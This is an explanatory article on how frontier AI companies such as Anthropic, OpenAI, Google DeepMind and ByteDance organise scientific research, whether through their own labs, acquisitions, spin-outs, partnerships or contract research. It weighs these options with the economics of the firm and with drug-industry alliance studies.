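# Should AI companies do scientific research in-house or with outside laboratories?

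## What choices do AI companies have, and what has each one chosen?

AI companies, meaning the developers of the most capable general AI models (frontier models), sell those models to scientists and now also use them to make scientific discoveries themselves. The work spans biology, chemistry, materials science and mathematics. When it requires experiments, a company can build its own laboratory, buy a firm that has the right people, or work with universities, drug makers and firms that run experiments for a fee. The choice affects who directs the research, who sees the data and who owns the results. Most companies combine these options.

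Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combines in-house research, which it directs, staffs and owns, with partnerships, in which an outside body contributes experiments, data or expertise and keeps some rights over the work. In September 2026 its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to the news agency Reuters that the company runs a wet laboratory, a place for physical experiments with cells, chemicals or biological samples, in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the interview, which appeared in Geo News' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026), he said that, like most biotech companies, Anthropic does some experiments in its own facilities and others through external partners.

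### How a discovery proceeds

A discovery usually begins with a hypothesis, an informed guess about how something works or where to find something new. Researchers design an experiment to test it, run the experiment and analyse the measurements. They then validate the finding by repeating the work or checking it with another method, preferably with people outside the original team. Finally, somebody turns the finding into a drug, a material or a tool. In practice, researchers repeat these steps many times. Anthropic describes science as a set of feedback loops, in which each result changes the question and the work starts again.

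In mathematics, an AI company can carry out the whole research process on computers. Anthropic used Claude to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and little human direction. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step, so even the validation needed no laboratory. Work on scientific software is similar. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that the company used Claude to speed up more than 30 open-source programs for predicting and designing biological molecules, by a factor of about four on average, in just under four weeks.

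Biology is different because someone eventually has to make the thing being studied and look at it. One example is Anthropic's work on vaults, which are large hollow protein shells in the cells of humans and many other organisms. Scientists first described vaults in 1986 and still do not know what they do. Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) presented the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotic cells, the simpler kind of cell that bacteria have.

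According to *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the team first used Claude to search a database of about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the vault protein. It found them in 29 major groups of bacteria and four of archaea, another kind of single-celled organism, but in fewer than 1% of species with sequenced genomes. The researchers then picked 44 candidates and, again with Claude's help, designed the DNA that would make cells produce them. The work up to this point needed only computers.

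The team then had to make the proteins in a laboratory to learn which ones would assemble into vault-like particles. Seven of the 44 did, and the researchers confirmed the structure of four with a cryo-electron microscope, which takes images of frozen samples. Under the researchers' guidance, Claude ran an open-source program that turns microscope images into a three-dimensional structure, and the first full model was ready after 34 hours. It showed a shell of 96 identical protein units, whereas a human vault usually has 78.

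The two kinds of step are less separate than this order suggests. Purifying vault particles normally takes about three days. Claude proposed loading the contents of the broken cells straight into the column that separates molecules by size, and this cut the time from cells to microscope sample to about 90 minutes. People still had to test the idea on real cells to find out whether it worked. The last step, use, is still far off because nobody knows what the particle does.

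Protein designs need laboratory testing even when the computer work goes well. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, with very little human help after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked across a set of 15 targets, but the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. A company that had only the designs would not have known which targets had the high success rates. Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two external laboratories tested the proteins.

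An AI company can usually handle the hypothesis, the design and much of the analysis with its own models and computers. The experiment needs a laboratory, and so does most validation outside mathematics and computing. Putting a result to use can require much more. In medicine, it requires preclinical work, which comes before any test in people, then clinical trials and a regulator's approval. OpenAI says it takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to get from choosing a biological target to approval in the United States.

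### The arrangements, from most to least integrated

The arrangements differ in who supplies the missing steps and what they get in return. The most integrated is the company's **own laboratory**. Its employees choose the questions, run the experiments and keep the records, including those of failed experiments, and the company owns the results.

Anthropic formed its biology research group in the spring of 2026 and introduced it in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), a post about an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. The group's stated purpose is fundamental biology: searching DNA data for unfamiliar protein families, generating many hypotheses and testing them at the bench. This explains why a company spokesperson told Reuters that the group's laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic says the work required its own laboratory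 and a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments.

Reuters' sources also described an ambition to have Claude direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention. Most of this has yet to happen. Kauderer-Abrams spoke of "very early innings", and human scientists perform all of the laboratory work, according to the research group's announcement as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

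Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, has planned a more automated facility. In December 2025 it promised to open its first automated laboratory in the UK during 2026 (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government*). At the materials science laboratory, Google's Gemini models would direct robots that make and measure hundreds of materials a day, and researchers would oversee the work. As of early December 2026, the opening remains unconfirmed.

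A company can also get people and tools through an **acquisition**. Once the purchase closes, the buyer directs the firm's staff and takes over its technology and data, except what belongs to the firm's customers. Companies make acquisitions for very different purposes. In April 2026, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a young company applying AI to biotechnology. Media reports put the price at about $400 million in stock. Anthropic confirmed the purchase but would not discuss the price. It told Reuters that Coefficient would help it build tools for drug development.

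OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra Bio is less directly connected to laboratory work. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, October 2026) reports that the start-up makes AI agents that monitor studies, track development timelines and spot likely delays for drug companies. OpenAI is adding the team and its software to Rosalind, its set of models and tools for life-science research. The purchase helps OpenAI serve the organisations that run experiments and trials, but does not give it a place to run its own.

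In a **separately financed spin-out**, the AI company turns a research unit into a separate company with its own managers, investors, data and patents, and benefits through the shares it keeps. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did this with its drug discovery team, which became Anew Labs. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance AI drug discovery unit raises $290M at $1.5B*, cited a Reuters report that the new company had raised $290 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion and that ByteDance would keep 56%. About 50 core staff were to move to Anew Labs, along with the algorithms, the technology platform and the drug candidates. ByteDance's cloud division still supplies the computing power.

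The separation is therefore partial, since ByteDance keeps control and Anew Labs depends on it for a basic input. At that valuation, $290 million is about 19% of the company, which leaves roughly a quarter of the shares with holders the reports do not identify.

Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, is an older example with far more money. The Chinese business reporter 吕 (2026), in *字节拆出一家AI制药公司，首轮融资2.9亿美元，估值15亿美元*, puts its May 2026 funding round at $2.1 billion. Isomorphic works with drug makers and also develops its own drug candidates. A spin-out can therefore have its own partnerships, and it faces the same choice between in-house and outside research.

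In a **joint laboratory**, two organisations share the direction and the cost, and they have to agree in advance how to divide data and results. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, set one up with the American drug maker Eli Lilly in January 2026. 吕 reports a commitment of more than $1 billion over five years and a plan to link computer predictions and wet-laboratory experiments in a closed loop, so that each informs the next. Nvidia is more a supplier to AI companies than an AI company itself, but any company that has models and lacks a drug maker's laboratories could make a similar arrangement.

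A **research collaboration** is a looser arrangement in which the partners keep separate staff and facilities and work together on a defined problem. Each partner normally directs its own part and holds the data it produces, and ownership of the results depends on the contract. Anthropic (2026) announced two such collaborations in February, several months before its own laboratory became public knowledge. One is with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, and centres on the institute's Janelia campus in Virginia. The partners are developing specialised AI agents for laboratories, connected to instruments and the software that analyses their output.

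The other collaboration is with the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle. It aims to coordinate several agents, for example one that combines different kinds of biological data and another that helps design experiments. The scientists stay in charge of the research direction. Anthropic says that in return it gets detailed feedback from daily scientific work, including failures that do not show up in controlled tests. Its announcement covers the goals of both collaborations but not who owns the data or discoveries, which would matter most if one of them produced something valuable.

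A company can also use what it develops with a collaborator in its own laboratory. Anthropic and the Howard Hughes institute developed the Model Hardware Standard, a protocol through which Claude can control laboratory equipment. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, infers that the Bay Area laboratory will use it. Google DeepMind's collaboration with Molecule.one gave it access to experimental chemistry without waiting for a laboratory of its own. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, the two companies invented and confirmed a new chemical process in 31 days, "near-autonomously" by their own description.

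In **contract research**, an outside organisation runs experiments or trials for a fee. The client decides what to test and normally owns the results. The outside testing of Claude's protein binders followed the same division of labour. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *临床资产为零，估值15亿美元* (2026) that Anew Labs sends all of its wet-laboratory work to contractors. According to the article, this is a weakness because Anew Labs wants to use experimental results to improve its algorithms, and so depends on how willingly its contractors pass data back. A client may own the results under the contract but receive little more than a final report, without the failed runs and raw measurements that a model could learn from.

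In the least integrated arrangement, an AI company **sells access to its models** and leaves the science to the customer. The customer chooses the question, keeps the data and owns the discovery, unless the contract provides otherwise. The two negotiate separately whether the AI company may also learn from that data. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Science, an application that connects its existing models to scientific databases and analysis tools. On its product page, *Claude Science (beta)*, Anthropic offers to run full analyses on the customer's own computers and to give research organisations it has vetted wider access to sensitive biology functions.

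OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, chemistry and drug discovery that it introduced in April 2026. The drug makers Amgen and Moderna use it in their research, according to 吕, and OpenAI also has a partnership with Novo Nordisk. Some companies also provide access without selling it. Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority use of several of its scientific models under the same agreement as the materials laboratory, and Anthropic gives grants to researchers as well as charging for Claude.

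The table sets out the usual position under each arrangement. A contract can change almost any entry, particularly in the middle rows.

| Arrangement | Who directs the work | Who holds the data | Who owns the result | Examples, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own laboratory | AI company | AI company | AI company | Anthropic's Bay Area laboratory; Google DeepMind's UK laboratory (planned) |
| Acquisition | AI company, after the purchase | AI company, except for customers' data | AI company | Coefficient Bio (Anthropic); Orchestra Bio (OpenAI) |
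| Separately financed spin-out | The new company's managers; the parent may keep control | The new company | The new company; the parent holds shares | Anew Labs (ByteDance); Isomorphic Labs (Google) |
| Joint laboratory | Both partners | Both, as agreed | Divided by contract | Nvidia and Eli Lilly |
| Research collaboration | Each partner, for its own part | Usually whoever produced it | Divided by contract | Anthropic with the Howard Hughes and Allen institutes; Google DeepMind with Molecule.one |
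| Contract research | The client | The client, though the contractor may keep raw records | The client | Anew Labs' wet-laboratory work |
| Selling model access | The customer | The customer | The customer | Claude Science; GPT-Rosalind |

Anthropic appears in more rows of the table than any other company. OpenAI focuses on software and sales to drug makers, and its known purchase in this field fits that pattern. Google's work is spread widely but divided between separate organisations, with DeepMind doing general science and Isomorphic working on drugs. ByteDance has gone furthest in moving the work out of the parent company, though it has kept a majority of the shares.

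### Stated motives and outside readings

Anthropic argues on practical grounds that its own laboratory gives it speed and firsthand experience of biology. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the company can do some things much faster itself and outsources work when that is more efficient. The company also cites its broader mission to develop powerful AI that benefits the world, and Kauderer-Abrams sees the life sciences as by far the biggest opportunity to do that. For the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the matter is also personal because his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

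Google DeepMind says its laboratory is meant to shorten the search for new materials, such as superconductors that work at ordinary temperature and pressure. OpenAI says it wants to help scientists make discoveries and then manage the work of turning them into treatments. For the second aim, it bought a company whose product coordinates drug development.

ByteDance has ample money to develop drugs in-house, and the reasons given for not doing so come from unnamed sources, since the company had not commented when 吕 wrote. By the industry's rule of thumb, a drug takes about ten years and a billion dollars, whereas an internet company is used to changing its products quickly and judging staff on the results. People in the industry told 吕 that incentives and evaluations become misaligned when one organisation does both kinds of work. A separate company can also attract drug specialists and investors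 from the industry more easily. Anew Labs' investors include Sino Biopharmaceutical, a large Chinese drug maker with the clinical and sales operations that Anew Labs lacks.

吕 places Anthropic among the companies that develop their own drugs and bear the risk of failure, and OpenAI and Nvidia among those that supply tools to drug makers. The distinction is useful, but Anthropic does not fit neatly into either group. In June 2026 Kauderer-Abrams announced preclinical work on diseases that drug companies do not find financially attractive. But the company told Reuters that it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies", and it sells Claude Science to those same companies. Deutscher takes the statement as a hint that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug makers instead of bringing them to market.

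R&D World is more sceptical. It describes the company as trying to look like a drug developer to the customers it hopes to sell software to, and notes that Kauderer-Abrams did not explain what would happen to a promising drug candidate. The two readings are compatible, because a programme that exists partly to show customers what Claude can do could still produce a molecule worth licensing.

Health research may also improve the image of an industry that many people distrust. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said Anthropic aimed to tackle neglected diseases before staff and the public lose faith that AI justifies the loss of jobs and possibly lives. According to Mills, AI companies in general want to be able to claim credit for things like curing cancer. Investors give them a commercial motive too, as several told Axios, the outlet Mills writes for, that with stock market listings approaching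 they want to know how many new markets AI companies can enter.

A single anonymous source and a reporter's judgement are weak evidence of what a company's leaders want, but the motive matters when choosing between in-house research and a partnership. A company that wants credit for a cure has a reason to keep the discovery in-house, because a partner would share the credit. If the company mainly wants to sell models, a drug maker's success with Claude or GPT-Rosalind may be the better advertisement, and the AI company does not have to pay for the trials.

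## When does economic theory favour doing research in-house?

Anthropic says it runs experiments itself when that is faster and outsources them when that is more efficient. Economists have studied this kind of choice since Coase (1937) asked, in *The Nature of the Firm*, why companies exist when people could buy every service they need on the market. He answered that using the market has a cost, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and then negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

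A long contract with an outside supplier only partly avoids these costs, because the buyer cannot forecast exactly what it will want. Coase thought this mattered more for services than for goods, whose main features a contract can state in advance. Ordering a standard piece of DNA is much like buying goods, but exploratory biology is harder to specify in advance. Anthropic's team, for example, changed how it purified vault particles after Claude suggested a shortcut. Such a change may require a new protocol and a new price if an outside laboratory does the work, whereas a company can simply tell its own employees to make it.

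Coase also explained why one firm does not do everything. A company should grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market. The internal cost rises as managers take on more activities, especially if those activities are far apart or unlike each other. A wet laboratory, with its perishable samples and safety rules, has little in common with a data centre, so an AI company should expect the cost of managing one to be high.

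Later economists, among them Oliver Williamson in 1979, added that trouble is likely when one side must make an investment that is worth less outside the relationship and the contract does not settle how to divide the gains (summarised in Grossman and Hart, 1986, *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*). Once that side has invested, its partner can take advantage of this to demand better terms, which economists call **hold-up**. A laboratory faces this risk if it rebuilds its instruments and software around one company's model. The risk is small if the new set-up works equally well with a rival's model, because the laboratory can switch.

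Transaction-cost theory favours in-house research when the work is hard to specify, changes often and needs equipment or training that suits only one partner. It favours contractors for standard tests that many firms sell.

### A break-even calculation

Part of this reasoning fits into a formula. Take a test cycle to be one round of preparing, running and measuring an experiment. A company's own laboratory pays for itself when the number of cycles per year exceeds

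**F / (p + t + v·d − c)**

Here F is the annual fixed cost of the company's own laboratory, and c is the additional cost of each cycle run there. An outside laboratory charges p per cycle, and arranging and supervising each outside cycle costs t. Working in-house saves d days per cycle, each worth v. The denominator is the saving on each cycle.

As an invented example, suppose an in-house laboratory costs $20 million a year, an outside cycle costs $100,000 plus $20,000 in contracting, and an in-house cycle costs $50,000. Working in-house also saves ten days per cycle, worth $3,000 each. The saving per cycle is then $100,000 + $20,000 + $30,000 − $50,000 = $100,000, so the laboratory breaks even at 200 cycles a year, or about four a week. At 300 cycles the company gains $10 million a year by having its own laboratory, and at 100 cycles it loses $10 million.

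If outside laboratories cut their price to $50,000, the threshold doubles to 400 cycles. The threshold also depends on the value of each day saved, which is the hardest figure to estimate. If the saved days are worth nothing, because the team has other work to finish before it can use the results, the threshold is 286 cycles. If each day is worth $10,000, it is 118.

AI probably increases both the number of cycles and the value of a day. Models can propose more hypotheses than a human team, and when they also speed up design and analysis, the experiment is more often the step that holds up the work. But the fixed cost covers only the experiments the equipment can perform. A company that spreads 200 cycles over proteins, batteries and superconductors may need several laboratories, none of which would reach its threshold.

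The formula also omits the value of failed runs and other raw records as training data. If a company gets these records only from its own laboratory and they are worth $25,000 per cycle, the threshold falls from 200 to 160. Whether it needs to own a laboratory to get them depends on what a contract can cover.

### Hold-up and ownership

A second invented example shows what happens when a contract cannot cover an important investment. An AI company could spend $10 million to adapt its model to an outside laboratory's instruments. This would add $16 million to the value of their joint work but would be useless anywhere else. The two sides would bargain over the $16 million after the company had spent the money, and an even split would give the company $8 million, which is $2 million less than it spent. The company foresees this and does not invest, so the two sides together miss a gain of $6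 million, even though neither has broken a promise.

If the company owned the laboratory and its results, it would keep the full 16 and would invest. But suppose the laboratory's scientists can make an extra effort that costs them 6 and also adds 16. They would make that effort if the laboratory were independent and the gains were split evenly, since they would get 8, but not if they were employees with no share in the results.

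| Who owns the results | Does the AI company invest? (cost 10, adds 16) | Does the laboratory make the effort? (cost 6, adds 16) | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with an even split | No, it would get back 8 | Yes, it gets back 8 | 10 |
| AI company | Yes, it gets back 16 | No, it would get back 0 | 6 |
| Laboratory | No, it would get back 0 | Yes, it gets back 16 | 10 |
| Either, with a complete contract | Yes | Yes | 16 |

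Buying the laboratory solves the company's problem but creates one for the laboratory, and in this case it reduces the total gain from 10 to 6. If the laboratory's effort were less important, costing 3 and adding 8, the even split would produce a total gain of only 5, and ownership by the company would be better.

Grossman and Hart's theory generalises this result. They define ownership of an asset as holding the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide anything about the asset that a contract has not settled. In their simplest example, a publisher has contracted for a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants another print run. If the contract does not mention one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more copies.

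In their model, the two firms first make investments that a contract cannot specify. Later they learn what needs doing and negotiate. If the talks failed, each owner would use its own assets as it liked, and this gives each side a fallback payoff. The talks do succeed, and the two sides share the improvement equally:

**payoff = own fallback + ½ × (joint value − both fallbacks)**

In the example, the adapted model is worth nothing to the company if talks with an independent laboratory fail, so an even split gives the company half of 16. If the company owns the laboratory, it would still have the whole 16 if talks failed. Half of each side's incentive to invest comes from what it would get if talks failed, even though they never do.

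In the full model, an owner of both firms invests too much, because it can fall back on running both purely for its own benefit. The other side invests too little. Under separate ownership, both sides invest moderately. Integration is therefore best when one side's investment matters far more than the other's, and separate ownership is best when both matter.

Grossman and Hart also criticise the older theory by pointing out that a self-interested supplier does not become obedient by becoming an employee. They add that a buyer cannot avoid all harm by leaving the purchased firm alone and paying its manager the firm's entire profit, because an owner cannot credibly promise to intervene only when it would help. Residual rights cover the decisions that nobody could list beforehand. Founders who sell a start-up to an AI company in return for a promise of scientific freedom face this difficulty.

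Buying a firm can also give the buyer less control than it seems to. In Grossman and Hart's example, a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer may find it no easier to get special service than before. An AI company that buys a small biotechnology firm acquires its equipment, patents and data, but much of the firm's value may lie in what its scientists know and choose to do.

Their evidence comes from American insurance, where the asset is a list of clients. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance but only about 12% in life insurance. This fits the theory, because life insurance customers switch less often and renewals depend less on the agent's effort. But the comparison covers only one industry, and other differences between the products could explain part of the gap.

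### When the product is a discovery

Aghion and Tirole (1994) applied the theory to research, and *Incitations à innover* (Aghion 2016) sets out their model step by step. The model has a research unit and a customer that can use the innovation. The chance of success rises with the researchers' effort and the customer's investment. If the customer owns the innovation, the researchers get no reward for success, so they make no effort, while the customer invests the efficient amount. If the research unit owns it, the two sides split its value, and both contribute, but less than would be ideal.

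The economic model predicts that independent bodies will do most basic research, where scientists' ideas matter most, and that companies will do more of the applied research, where money and equipment matter more. By that reasoning, it is surprising that Anthropic chose fundamental biology for its own laboratory, unless its AI model and the people who train it matter more to the research than the bench scientists do.

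The assumption that employees make no effort is extreme. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) allows for a minimum level of effort that researchers make without a financial reward, out of curiosity, ego or concern for their careers. An AI company can also offer its scientists shares and unusual amounts of computing power. The more these things motivate researchers, the less a company loses by bringing them in-house.

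A research unit that ought to own its discovery may also lack the money to buy the rights from the customer. Merges and Lerner (1997), in *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, found support for this in 200 biotechnology contracts, where the smaller firm held more control rights when its finances were healthier. Their results on the stage of the project fitted the theory less well. An AI company is usually far richer than a university laboratory or a start-up, so it may own the results even when the other side's effort matters more.

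The funder also faces a risk, because it cannot easily see how a laboratory spends its money. Lerner and Malmendier (2005), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, examined the risk that a biotechnology firm will use a partner's funds to subsidise other projects. In their model, the best remedy is an option for the funder to end the agreement and keep broad rights to the abandoned project, which disciplines outside researchers without the funder having to buy the laboratory.

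Economists also disagree about whether contracts are as limited as these models assume. Tirole points out that people who can foresee what a discovery would be worth do not have to describe it in advance. They could agree that, after the research, the laboratory will offer one technique, which the customer can either take for a set fee or refuse and pay nothing. If they could rule out any later deal, they could give the laboratory whatever share of the discovery's value they liked.

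In practice, the customer and the laboratory can usually make a new deal later. The customer can refuse a useful technique and then buy it for half its value, so the laboratory can never count on more than half. The case for ownership therefore depends largely on the two sides being unable to rule out renegotiation.

Ambec and Poitevin (2001), in *Organizational design of R&D activities*, ask why in-house and outside research coexist, using a model that does not rely on incomplete contracts. In the 1990s the drug maker Merck spent about 5% of its research budget outside its own laboratories, while at other top drug companies the outside share could reach 80%. In their model, researchers know more than anyone else about what it will cost to develop a discovery, and an independent laboratory has to raise money from outsiders who know even less.

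If the most valuable discoveries are also the cheapest to develop, profits vary widely between success and failure. Outside finance handles this risk poorly, so in-house research does better. If high revenues come with high development costs, the costs partly offset the revenues, so profits vary less and an independent laboratory does better.

### The difficulty of selling information

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, identified a problem with selling a discovery. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. Suppose an AI company's model identifies a protein that would make a good drug target. A drug maker will not pay much before learning which protein it is, and may see no need to pay afterwards.

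Arrow suggests that buyers may base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. They would then pay too little for an unusually good discovery, which gives its owner a reason to develop it in-house. Secrecy gives only partial protection, however, because using information in a product reveals some of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Patents make discoveries easier to sell because a seller with legal rights over the use of an invention can show it to buyers before they pay. They work better for a specific molecule than for a hypothesis or a laboratory technique. Keeping a discovery also has a drawback, which Arrow notes: its owner may be less able to exploit it than others. An AI company that has found a drug target but never run a clinical trial is in this position.

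The same difficulty affects an AI company that wants to buy data, as it may not know how much the data will improve its model until it has trained on them. Small trials can help whichever side is buying. For example, a drug maker that has run experiments but not published them can ask a model to predict the results. It then learns how good the model is without the AI company having to explain how the model works.

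Another reason Arrow expected large companies to do research is that they can bear the risk. Full insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed, but a corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer. AI companies have the money to do this. Even so, Arrow did not conclude that research belongs inside companies. He thought individual talent probably mattered much more than the firm as an organisation, and suggested research contracts with individuals, who could rent the equipment they needed. He also argued that information should ideally be free to everyone who can use it, since copying it costs so little. A company can therefore have a good private reason to keep a discovery in-house when the public would benefit more from its release.

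### Knowledge and assets that a company needs anyway

A company has to know something about a field to buy research well. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term **absorptive capacity** for a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that a firm builds it by doing its own research. An in-house laboratory may be worthwhile even if outsiders make all the important discoveries, because its staff can tell a good partner from a bad one, notice when a contractor's measurements look wrong and find out which of the company's AI model's suggestions would never work in a laboratory.

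This argument supports doing some research in-house, but not all of it. A small laboratory may be enough to judge outside work, a benefit the break-even formula leaves out because it counts only the experiments the laboratory performs. In-house experts also may not give honest advice. Ambec and Poitevin acknowledge the common view that an internal research unit helps a firm evaluate new technology, but object that the unit may hide the low value of its own discoveries if its rewards depend on them. What the unit reveals depends on how the firm pays and promotes its researchers.

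David Teece argued in 1986 that an innovation usually needs **complementary assets**, such as manufacturing, distribution and customer service, before it earns money. If competitors can easily copy the innovation, much of the profit goes to whoever controls those assets, particularly if they are specialised and hard to replace. For a new drug, they include the ability to run trials, deal with regulators, manufacture to a high standard and sell to health systems, all of which drug makers can already do.

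An AI company can build these assets, buy them or share the profit with a company that has them. Building them makes little sense for a single molecule. If the AI company has a strong patent, it can license the molecule to a drug maker on good terms, because the drug maker cannot simply copy it. Its bargaining position is weaker if it has only a promising hypothesis, because a drug maker that hears the idea already has the means to use it. Absorptive capacity can therefore justify an in-house laboratory for early-stage research, while complementary assets favour a partnership for the later stages.

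### Where AI strains the theory

All of these theories predate current AI, and most of the formal models consider one project with two parties. A company that trains a frontier model for general use can apply it to proteins, materials and mathematics without paying the whole cost again. This makes it cheaper to enter a new field, at least for the work done on computers, though a laboratory is much less flexible.

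A conflict with a partner over one project can also affect other projects. Aghion describes a research unit that has made one innovation and expects it to lead to another. The unit may withhold information about the first from its customer, for fear that the customer will compete for the second. A drug maker has a similar reason to be careful with an AI company. If the company starts its own programme in one disease, customers working on other diseases may worry that it will use the same model to enter theirs. If an in-house programme earns 6 but drives away partnerships worth 7, the company is worse off by 1.

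A company with many partners also has a reputation to lose. Grossman and Hart treat the relationship as a one-off, and say that repeated dealings should help to enforce informal promises whether or not the two sides belong to the same firm. If an AI company exploits one laboratory's dependence on it and other laboratories find out, they may refuse to work with it. This risk makes hold-up less likely than in the example.

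AI may also make research easier to put into a contract. Software agents that plan experiments and operate instruments can record every step, and a contract can require both sides to share the records. Grossman and Hart assume that ownership itself reveals nothing extra, since a contract can allow any audit that an owner could carry out. On that view, a company can see a laboratory's failed runs without owning the laboratory. But it has to request the records in advance, and it may not think to ask for the most useful ones. Logs also cannot show whether an AI company has put its best people on a partner's problem or kept them for its own.

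AI could shift even the basic comparison of market and internal costs in favour of either in-house or outside research. Coase observed in a footnote about the telephone that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm, so firms may become larger or smaller depending on which cost falls more. AI agents can help a company manage its own laboratory, but they can also compare suppliers, draft contracts and follow outside studies, as Orchestra Bio's software does. In the break-even formula, cheaper supervision of contractors lowers t, which raises the number of cycles needed to justify a laboratory, while cheaper internal work lowers c, which reduces that number.

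## What happened when drug makers and earlier industrial laboratories faced this choice?

Drug makers have had to choose between their own research and other people's for decades, and they have left good records. American regulators put almost every new drug through the same series of human trials, so economists can compare projects from different companies. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group. Phase 2 tests dosage and effectiveness in a larger group of patients. It has the lowest success rate of the three phases. Phase 3 tests benefit and safety on a much larger scale, and the regulator then reviews the results.

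Manufacturers of chemicals, telephones and electrical equipment faced the choice earlier. Their history has less detail about individual projects, but it shows what happened to whole laboratories over several decades.

### Did drug makers buy lemons?

In the 1980s, young biotechnology firms had most of the expertise in genetic engineering, and established drug makers had to decide whether to hire them or learn the techniques themselves. In a 1990 study of 92 biotechnology projects, Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School found that drug makers were more likely to do the work in-house when they had few outside firms to choose from, as the theory of hold-up predicts. This finding does not show whether the drug makers chose well.

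In 1997, Pisano found in a sample of 260 biotechnology projects that partnered drugs did worse than those that firms developed alone. A biotechnology firm knows more about its drugs than a buyer does, so it could develop the best ones itself and license out the rest, selling the right to develop and market them. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the American word for a bad used car. But Pisano counted a drug for two diseases as two products, although licences rarely divide a drug in this way. *Lemons, or squeezed for resources?* (2017) points out that thousands of firms have promising products but too little money to finish the trials. Such a firm may have to sell even its best drug.

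Drug companies seem to have worried more than they needed to that biotechnology firms were offering them weak drugs. According to *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality*, inexperienced biotechnology firms accepted much lower payments in their first alliance, even though jointly developed drugs were more likely to advance than those developed by a single company. Investors valued the firms more highly afterwards, so the firms may have gained a reputation in return for the discount.

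A larger study also contradicts Pisano's result. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, followed about 1,900 drugs from more than 900 firms between 1988 and 2000. They estimated the chance of completing each phase, controlling for factors including the type of disease, the year and the firm's experience. An alliance made no difference in phase 1. Partnered drugs had a success rate 9 percentage points higher than other drugs in phase 2, where the average was 72.5%, and 14 points higher in phase 3, where the average was 61.2%.

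Experience may explain part of this. A firm that had worked on one phase 3 drug had a predicted success rate of 51% in that phase, compared with 81% for a firm that had worked on 30. Experience with the particular type of disease made no measurable difference once Danzon and colleagues allowed for total experience. A small firm may therefore benefit more from a partner's skill in running large trials than from the partner's knowledge of the disease. However, when Danzon and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between the 22 largest firms, their estimate became too imprecise to detect an effect of experience.

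There was one possible sign that small firms were licensing out their weaker drugs. Those they licensed to medium-sized firms were 9 percentage points less likely than average to complete phase 1. Drugs licensed to large firms did not show this gap, perhaps because large drug makers are better at recognising a poor drug.

The database probably missed many early failures, since 88% of its projects completed phase 1, compared with about half in more recent data. Danzon and colleagues also counted any alliance that began before the end of a phase, so a partner could have waited for encouraging signs before signing.

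### Why the comparison is difficult

Companies don't choose drugs for partnerships at random, so partnered and in-house drugs can have different success rates even if partnership has no effect. Suppose half of all drugs have a 20% chance of approval, half have a 4% chance, and partnership changes neither figure. A drug maker that can tell the two kinds apart will license only the better ones from other companies, while its own laboratory produces an even mix. Its licensed drugs will succeed 20% of the time and its own 12%, so partnership will look valuable. If only the sellers can tell the two kinds apart, they may offer only the worse ones, and partnership will look harmful.

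Another difficulty is that most studies count a drug as successful when its owner moves it to the next phase, which is a decision managers make. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, examined these decisions for 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature drug makers with early-stage firms, which had revenue of no more than $30 million and often only one or two drugs. They also separated early-stage firms with less than $30 million in cash from those with more.

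| Type of firm | Drugs in phase 1 | Moved to phase 2 within two years | Of those, moved to phase 3 within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Early-stage, little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The early-stage firms with more cash took most of their drugs into phase 2 and almost none further. Tumours shrank in only 4% of the patients in their phase 2 trials, compared with 12% in the trials of mature firms. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with one real product are reluctant to abandon it, since their jobs may depend on it, and that spare cash lets them continue. The small firms' drugs were no more novel, and the few that reached the market sold less, so these firms do not seem to have been making bolder bets.

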